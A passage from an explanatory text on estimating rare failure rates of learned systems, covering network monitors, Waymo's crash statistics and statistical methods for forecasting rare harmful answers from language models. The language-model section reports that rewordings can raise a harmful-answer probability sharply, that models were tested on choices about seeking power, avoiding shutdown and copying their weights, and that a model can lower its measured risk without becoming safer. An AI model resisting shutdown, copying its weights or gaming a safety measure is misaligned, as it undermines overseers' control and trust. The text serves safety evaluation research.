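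But this takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that all 100 boxes meet the limit, the tester needs 99.95% confidence in each one. That requires about 7,600 error-free tests per box, or 760,000 in total. The tests must also use fresh data, because a box drawn around correct decisions will contain few errors among those same decisions. If the tester treats the network and monitor as one unit, 3,000 error-free runs from the operational profile support the same overall limit. The larger test would also show that no single group of inputs has a high error rate.

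A monitor that rejects everything would make the network completely safe but useless, as Bensalem and colleagues point out. Even with a useful monitor, the system must do something safe after a warning, such as switching to a simpler controller or, for the underwater robot, backing away from the pipeline.

An average failure probability may also be too coarse for the system-level calculation. Bensalem and colleagues consider it sufficient only if the network's failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, engineers need an estimate for each input to see whether the network fails in the same conditions as its backup. The local tests are then useful in themselves. For example, engineers could match estimates for individual images with the sonar's record at the same places to find out whether the camera and the sonar both fail over the same patch of seabed, which they can't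 learn from a single average.

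## Driverless cars: failure rates counted on the road

Engineers can also skip the fault tree, run the whole system and count its failures. Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles on public roads for this to work for some kinds of failure. The count reflects everything that affects safety, including the tyres, the learned software and the remote staff who help a car that gets stuck. For a car, exposure is measured in distance, and the most serious failure is a fatal crash. US traffic crashes killed only 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so driverless cars must cover a very long distance before anyone can show that their death rate is lower.

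### How far a test drive would have to go

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out this distance at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The simplest case is a run without a single death. If the true rate is $p$ deaths per mile, the 3/n rule gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

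Estimating the death rate precisely takes much longer. A count of $N$ deaths has a 95% margin of error of about $1.96/\sqrt{N}$ as a share of the count, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the hundred cars 400 years.

Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. The difference of 11 is just large enough to rule out chance at the 95% level. But cars that were 20% safer would pass this test only about half the time, because they would often cause more than 43 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also objects to the bell-curve approximation behind the figure, which is inaccurate for small numbers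 of crashes. The error is modest with 43 deaths. An exact calculation gives a 7% chance of 43 or fewer deaths at the human rate, instead of 5%.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before driverless cars go on sale. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant asked why the fleet should have only a hundred cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Fleets have grown, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove about 51 million miles without a human driver between April and June 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months and 5 billion would take about 25 years. But these cars already carry passengers, so the miles come too late to help decide whether to put the cars on the road.

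### Giving credit for what engineers already know

The calculation for a clean run does not use anything engineers learned before the test drive. For example, they may have verified by conventional methods that a simple backup system can bring the car to a safe stop. Bayesian statistics can include such evidence, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody knows enough to specify one in that much detail, so some of the details have to be invented. When there are few or no deaths to learn from, the invented details can determine the answer, as Littlewood and Strigini's calculations for software showed.

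Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, avoid this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. It has three steps:

1. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at most $\epsilon$", where $\epsilon$ is the developer's goal. The assessor also names a rate $p_l$ below which no real car could go, because tyres and engines occasionally fail.
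2. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this belief. The method finds the one that leads to the lowest final confidence in the claim that the rate is at most $p$.
3. It updates this least favourable prior with the miles driven and the deaths observed.

For a clean run, the least favourable prior contains only two possibilities. With probability $\theta$ the car only just meets the goal, and otherwise it only just misses the claim, which makes it as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable car. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is therefore at least

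$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p)^n} .$$

Setting this equal to the required confidence $c$ and solving for the distance gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta} .$$

Suppose the claim is that the car is as safe as human drivers, so $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, and the developer's goal is a car a hundred times safer. For 95% confidence, the distance depends on the prior confidence as follows:

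| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million. But the first assessor is already at least 90% sure that the car is as safe as human drivers, and the 69 million miles only raise that confidence from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to justify a prior belief strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. This prior also can't support a claim that the car is safer than its goal, however many miles it drives.

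A single death changes the calculation drastically. To claim a rate of at most $4.12 \times 10^{-9}$, a little under 40% of the human rate, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.88 billion miles with one death. Standard Bayesian inference with equal weight on every rate needs 1.15 billion. (The paper also gives a "classical" figure of 243 million, but that is just the distance at which one death makes the observed rate equal to the claim.)

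The conservative figure is so high because the death changes which prior is least favourable. A car that meets the goal might be nearly perfect, with a death rate of $p_l = 10^{-15}$. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. If the assessor set $p_l$ at $10^{-12}$ instead, the figure would fall to about 2.2 billion miles. Both values of $p_l$ are far too low to measure, so after a death the conservative method is sensitive to the assessor's guess.

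### Waymo's crashes so far

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's headline result of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo publishes the underlying data on its website, including a list of crashes that other researchers can check against federal records. The counts in the table follow from its published percentages and differences, and the 95% intervals treat the human figure as exactly known:

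| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The intervals assume that crashes happen independently. Even if the counts varied twice as much as this assumption implies, the interval for injury crashes would widen only to about 78% to 86%.

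The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a detached wheel, not a software error. Waymo's improvement over human drivers also varies greatly with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total.

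*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed study behind the method, covered 56.7 million miles. It estimated that Waymo's rate of airbag crashes at intersections was 91% lower than the human rate, with an interval from 76% to 98%. The data therefore show a large improvement for this type of crash, but Waymo's rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to a fiftieth of the human one.

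### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The bigger uncertainty is in the human figure. Waymo takes crashes from police records and distances from state traffic data for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then adjusts for where its own cars drive. If $m_i$ is the distance that Waymo drives in area $i$ and $b_i$ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

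$$B = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,b_i}{\sum_i m_i} .$$

This is the weighted sum from the weather example, with districts in place of weather. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If 80% of Waymo's driving is downtown, the benchmark is 5.2 crashes per million miles. The citywide average might be below 3 if residents drive mostly in the suburbs.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Usually only one of the cars in a robotaxi crash belongs to the company, so Waymo compares its rate with the number of crashed vehicles per mile. Nationally, there are 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

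Human drivers often don't report crashes. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so it multiplies the recorded human rate by about 1.5. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 74% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. The companies' reports on driverless cars had the opposite problem. Until a rule change in 2025, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurance-funded research institute IIHS, cleaned up the data and still found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

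Some differences remain between Waymo's driving and the human benchmark. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the traffic data are annual averages. Its cars sometimes drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure, but this can't explain the similar fall in airbag deployments. The benchmark also includes old cars and drunk drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Nobody has good data on how far sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't produce a crash rate for them.

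A percentage reduction can also be misleading when you compare cities. Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Its reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49 respectively.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. The three crashes in that combined category put rough limits on the fatal crash rate, leaving aside any crash for which Waymo has not yet obtained the police report. The 95% upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and 2.9 if all of them were. Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo's record would narrowly fail Kalra and Paddock's test for matching human drivers.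 Their human rate is not quite comparable, since it counts deaths instead of fatal crashes and includes freeways and country roads.

If Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones, they probably have fewer fatal ones too. I expect this to be true of ordinary collisions, but applying it to all crashes assumes that the failures peculiar to driverless cars are no deadlier than human errors.

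Waymo also recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such tests can only cover situations in which people crashed, so they leave out any situation that a person would handle easily but the software would not.

The target may be higher still. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that if robotaxis are to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". Showing a death rate a tenth of the human rate would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, or more than 13 years of driving at the pace of spring 2026.

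### Roadworks on the freeway

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles declared Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities. According to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

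The crash figures exclude freeways, so the ban doesn't contradict them. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, and says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' related concern that the data come only from urban roads the company had mapped beforehand. Good results on such roads are weak evidence of safety on roads with different speeds, layouts and hazards.

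The incidents would not have appeared in the crash statistics even if freeways had been included. Driving into a closed lane is a failure because it breaks a clear requirement, but it leads to a crash only if something is in the way. A regulator who waited for injuries would learn about the problem much later. Near misses are therefore valuable evidence if someone records them consistently.

The three cars that made the same mistake in the same place also show how a robotaxi fleet differs from human drivers. All the cars run similar software, so a scene that causes one to fail will probably cause others to fail too. This is a common-cause failure, and it makes past miles less informative than you would expect from their number. A scene that arises once in 100 million miles would have come up only two or three times in Waymo's record. If the fleet grew to drive two billion miles a year, the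 scene would come up about 20 times a year, and the cars might fail every time.

### When the software changes

This was the second freeway suspension of 2026. After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. At the end of November, Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reported that one of the two recalls still had no fix. A repair may not work, and it makes the system different from the one that drove the earlier miles.

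Reimer makes this objection to the crash record as a whole, because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. Waymo answers that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for each version, and that most of the miles are recent anyway. It also says it approves each new version through a separate process, using a safety case, and publishes the crash record only as a later check on that process.

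Comparing two editions of Waymo's data gives a rough idea of recent performance. The earlier edition covered 220.6 million miles through March 2026. The difference between the editions implies about 27 injury crashes from April to June, compared with about 161 expected for human drivers. This 83% reduction is close to the long-term average, which suggests that the cars on the road in spring were not much worse than their predecessors. Late reports and revised benchmarks may account for some of the difference between the editions.

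Waymo's fleet drives almost four million miles a week. In two weeks, it would have about five injury crashes at its present rate and 29 at the human rate, so an update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would soon be obvious. If the whole fleet ran an update that doubled Waymo's own injury rate, Waymo would need about five weeks to detect the change reliably, but it could not check for a change in the death rate this way.

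Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that supported the claim above. The assessor now states a confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. To make the same claim about the new version, the assessor needs:

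| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The same figures apply if the software stays the same but the car moves to a new city. The assessor can add the old miles to the new ones only with complete certainty. Even a 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required, and at 80% the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This happens because the assessor had good independent reasons to trust the old version but has only a comparison with it as grounds for trusting the new one.

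A longer clean record for the old version can eventually lower confidence in the new one. At first it raises confidence in both versions. Once the record is long enough, though, the least favourable explanation for it is that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is not, and it contains no evidence against this. The result is deliberately pessimistic, but it seems right that a company needs strong evidence about what the update changed before it relies on the old version's miles.

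### Why disengagements are not crashes

Crashes are rare, so researchers have looked for a more frequent event to track. In California, companies that test automated cars with a human driver on board must report disengagements, in which the car leaves automated mode and the human takes over. A steady fall in disengagements per mile might show that updates generally improve the software.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, examine 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, they assume that the number of disengagements in month $t$ follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, with mean

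$$e^{\alpha + \beta t}\, x_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is the number of miles driven that month. A negative $\beta$ means that the rate per mile is falling. The mileage is essential, since Waymo had the most disengagements (224) but the lowest rate, at 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was seven times as high.

For Waymo, $\beta$ was $-0.021$, or about 2% fewer disengagements per mile each month. The standard error was 0.011, which makes the improvement borderline. But a Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, and Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as that. Disengagements apparently came in clusters, perhaps because the cars spent some months on harder routes, so 224 of them hold only about as much information as 110 independent ones. Pan and colleagues widen the standard error by the square root of the excess variation:

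$$0.011 \times \sqrt{2.03} \approx 0.016 .$$

The 95% interval for $\beta$ then runs from about $-0.052$ to $+0.010$, which corresponds to anything from a 72% fall in the disengagement rate over two years to a 28% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. For Cruise and Pony AI, the improvement remained clear after the same correction.

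Even a clear fall in disengagements wouldn't show that a car had become safer. A cautious test driver may take over when nothing is wrong, which still counts as a disengagement. A driver may also miss a hazardous manoeuvre, which then never enters the data. Zhao and colleagues point out that better software can make this more likely, because drivers come to trust the car and pay less attention. If regulators judged companies by disengagements, the companies would also have a reason to discourage drivers from taking over. The disengagement rate also can't measure the same thing once there is no human driver to take over.

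Zhao and colleagues also applied reliability growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After correcting the models for their past errors, they estimated that the car had an even chance of driving another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before its next disengagement. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A model that has predicted well for years can still be wrong about the latest update. The update may have raised the failure rate sharply, and no one can tell from the data until the car fails again.

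## Language models: forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A popular language model can produce a rare failure within hours, whereas a robotaxi fleet takes years to drive far enough to reveal one. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in ten million. A developer who tries 100,000 requests before release has a 99% chance of seeing no such answer. But users who send 100 million requests will get about ten, and users sending requests at ChatGPT's volume would get about 250 a day.

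By the 3/n rule, 100,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate, which still allows 3,000 failures in 100 million requests. To lower the bound to one in ten million, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure, and a person or a program would have to judge every answer.

Language models also add a kind of randomness that most classifiers lack. A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually draws each token at random from probabilities that it has computed. It can therefore refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that request $x$ leads to a failure. The overall failure probability is the same integral as before, with $p(x)$ in place of a plain yes or no:

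$$\lambda = \int p(x)\,Op(x)\,dx .$$

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Each model first answered once, always choosing the most probable token, and then 10,000 times at random:

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
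|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing these models with one answer per request would make most of them look nearly safe and hide most of the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4.

### Extending a line through the riskiest requests

A test request that produced no failure can still be informative if the tester knows how likely it was to produce one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that have not yet occurred. Their method has five steps:

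1. Collect $m$ test requests from the distribution that the model will meet in use, and measure $p(x)$ for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$ and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, from their ranks, the share $S$ of all requests that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, through these ten points. The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer requests reach higher scores.
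5. Extend the line until $S = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of requests expected in use.

The last step gives the score that about one request in $n$ should exceed, and the corresponding probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}} .$$

(The paper prints $b$ with the wrong sign in the first of these formulas.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel kind, for which $\log S$ becomes a straight line far out in the tail. They support this assumption with an analogy to how a language model's errors shrink with more training, and with the fit to their data.

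A straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose one test request in 100 has a failure probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives 4.5 for one request in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests is therefore forecast to have a failure probability of about 0.04%, roughly 400 times the highest typically found in a test of 1,000 requests.

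### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Jones and colleagues first tested whether the method could predict misuse. For each of 19 chemical and biological topics, a model without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information. The targets were two versions of Claude and their base models. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability that a target would produce one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes a single run of the model. They based their forecasts on samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them on up to 90,000 others.

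They compared the tail line with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Tail line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any request in use | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests whose failure probability exceeds a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

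An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, which is large, but without a forecast the developer would know only that the test contained no failures. The errors also varied widely. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The tail line was too low in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%. Underestimates matter because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

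The results were much better when the failure probabilities were fairly high. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but forecasts that simply repeated the highest value in the test set would have been off by only a factor of three.

Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. In this test, the 100,000 varied inputs were system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a task. Their forecasts of the share of prompts that would make the model choose the misaligned answer were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for forecasts based on the bell curve. As they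 acknowledge, a model's choice between two given options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

All these forecasts extend the test by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion requests would require a billion requests. Jones and colleagues seem optimistic when they say they think the method would carry over to such volumes with only a little more extrapolation on the logarithmic graph. With 1,000 test requests, the line is fitted to ten points that span a single order of magnitude, from about one request in 100 to one in 1,000. A forecast for a billion requests would extend the line six orders of magnitude beyond those points.

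### Rare kinds of request

The forecast assumes that the tail stays straight beyond the test data and that the test set contains the kinds of request that cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine both assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The forecast will be too low if the riskiest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. Even when the tail is straight, random variation in the top ten scores makes the forecast noisy and, on average, somewhat too high.

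It is more dangerous for the test to miss a whole kind of request. Suppose one request in 10,000 is in a rare language in which the model's safety training barely works, and the model fails on 10% of these requests. A test with 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The tail line would then describe only the other requests, even if it fitted those well. In 100 million requests, the rare language would come up 10,000 times and cause about 1,000 failures.

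Jones and colleagues were unlikely to encounter this problem, because the same program wrote their test requests and the requests used to check the forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum used real chatbot messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 messages was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others, even though that was only about eight times as many messages.

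They address this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of requests into a small test set and a large set that represents deployment, and they adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, where they changed the model as little as possible, it fell by a factor of 3.2.

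This could make forecasts easier to trust, but the training needs examples of the rare requests, which a developer may not know about. A model can also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 full answers from larger models in a harder version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the retrained one in none.

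### Making a rare answer common

The forecasts require $p(x)$ for each test request, and for most failures no single sentence can represent all the harmful answers. Estimating $p(x)$ by plain sampling takes many samples when it is small. The usual alternative is importance sampling, which Mangal and colleagues planned to use for images.

Wu and Hilton (2024) compared it with a very different approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small models with one, two or four layers, which always chose the most probable token, so only the request was random. The requests came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. For each distribution and model, the methods had to estimate how likely the model was to output each of 256 rare tokens, whose probabilities were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.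 Each method could run the model 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton ran it 4.3 billion times to get the correct answers.

With requests drawn from a distribution $q$ that favours the rare token, the importance-sampling formula is

$$\lambda = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{Op(x)}{q(x)}\; I\{x \text{ causes a failure}\}\right].$$

If $q$ makes a request a thousand times more likely, a failure on it counts one thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton tried two ways of building $q$, both using the network's gradients to find tokens that make the rare output more likely.

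The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not require any sampled request to produce the failure. The better of its two versions records the network's internal activations just before the output for each sampled request. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the rare token. However, uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so some combinations may never occur with real requests.

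Both versions of importance sampling did better than this method, which did better than fitting a bell curve to the scores. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling requires finding a failing request first. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can work back to the input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

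Later research has continued both approaches. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply multilevel splitting to the activations of the same kind of small model. Which method does better depends on how the comparison penalizes errors. The measure that Wu and Hilton used penalizes an estimate ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high. This can make the older activation method score better, because it tends to overestimate. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that a method that uses no samples can beat random sampling, though so far only on untrained networks.

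Angell and colleagues instead hold the request fixed and study the model's randomly sampled answers. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sample from this version and correct the result with the formula above, applied to answers instead of requests. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$.

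Angell and colleagues also used their method to show how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the rewording most likely to get one. The lowest estimates are uncertain because the researchers checked their method against 10,000 plain samples per request, too few to confirm a probability of one in a million.

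Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) reach lower probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event and use that copy for importance sampling. They had reliable reference values for more than 300 events, some as rare as $10^{-9}$. For the simplest type of event, whether particular tokens appear, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at probabilities below $10^{-7}$, including the computation used for training. The random-walk method of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no examples in tests on events rarer than about $10^{-5}$.

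The training can also make one form of the failure common while leaving another rare. The samples will then miss the second form, and the estimate will be too low. A tester can't detect this from the samples. Splitting can similarly miss an isolated pocket of failing images. Yang and colleagues used models of 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, because checking the estimates takes many runs.

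Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer without building an unsafe version of the model. They start many answers from the original model and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they copy the answers that look likely to become harmful, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that every group of answers keeps its total probability. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end up harmful. They prove that this estimate is correct on average, however the method groups the answers. A single run can still be far off. If 999 runs in 1,000 give zero and one gives $10^{-3}$, the average is a correct $10^{-6}$, but no single run gives that value.

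### Error bars when the questions are related

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the highest failure probability among unseen requests, and the predictions fitted well. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every unseen request was very similar to some in the test set. This made the task easier than predicting how a model would respond to a new topic.

Related questions cause a similar problem in ordinary evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions as a random sample from a larger population and reporting a standard error with every score. If a model answers a share $\bar{s}$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage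 of text, Miller corrects for the similarity within groups. In a large test, the corrected standard error is almost exactly

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^{\,2}} .$$

$D_c$ is the sum of the differences between the score on each question in group $c$ and the average score $\bar{s}$. If a model tends to get all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, these differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one, so those questions give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

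Miller also suggests sampling several answers per question, which reduces the randomness in the answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Lowering the model's randomness setting is a poor substitute because it changes the model's behaviour. To compare two models, a tester should look at the difference in their scores on each question, since both usually do badly on the same ones. *evalci* (2026) provides software for these calculations and notes that all its methods are decades old.

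The simple formula is unreliable for rare failures. If a test produces no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval implies that the model never fails. The 3/n rule avoids this mistake, but $n$ must count independent requests. If 100,000 test requests consist of 1,000 topics with 100 rewordings each, and the rewordings of a topic always succeed or fail together, a test with no failures supports an upper bound of 0.3%, not 0.003%. In practice, outcomes vary more between rewordings, so the right bound lies between these two figures.

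NIST has begun to turn such advice into guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for evaluating AI are only starting to emerge. NIST invited comments on a draft guide to testing language models until March 31, 2026. In August it published a separate draft framework for testing many kinds of AI system, from statistical models to agents. The framework sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design tests for their own purposes, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

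The most specific statistical advice comes from a finished NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers to a benchmark of 200 questions and gets 90% right, its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 90%, but the estimate of its accuracy on similar questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

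Keller and colleagues estimate the wider accuracy with a model that allows for the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form,

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta + u_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of a correct answer to question $i$, $\beta$ reflects the language model's general ability and $u_i$ shows how easy the question is. In tests with 22 language models and three benchmarks, this approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods without such a model. It also identifies unusually hard questions. But similar questions are not necessarily what users ask, so a developer still needs the operational profile to turn the result into a failure probability.

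### A grader that is wrong once in a thousand times

Nobody can read millions of answers, so testers usually have another language model decide which ones are failures. Let $s$ be the share of real failures that this grader catches and $f$ the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. The measured failure rate is then

$$\lambda_{\text{measured}} = s\,\lambda + f\,(1-\lambda) .$$

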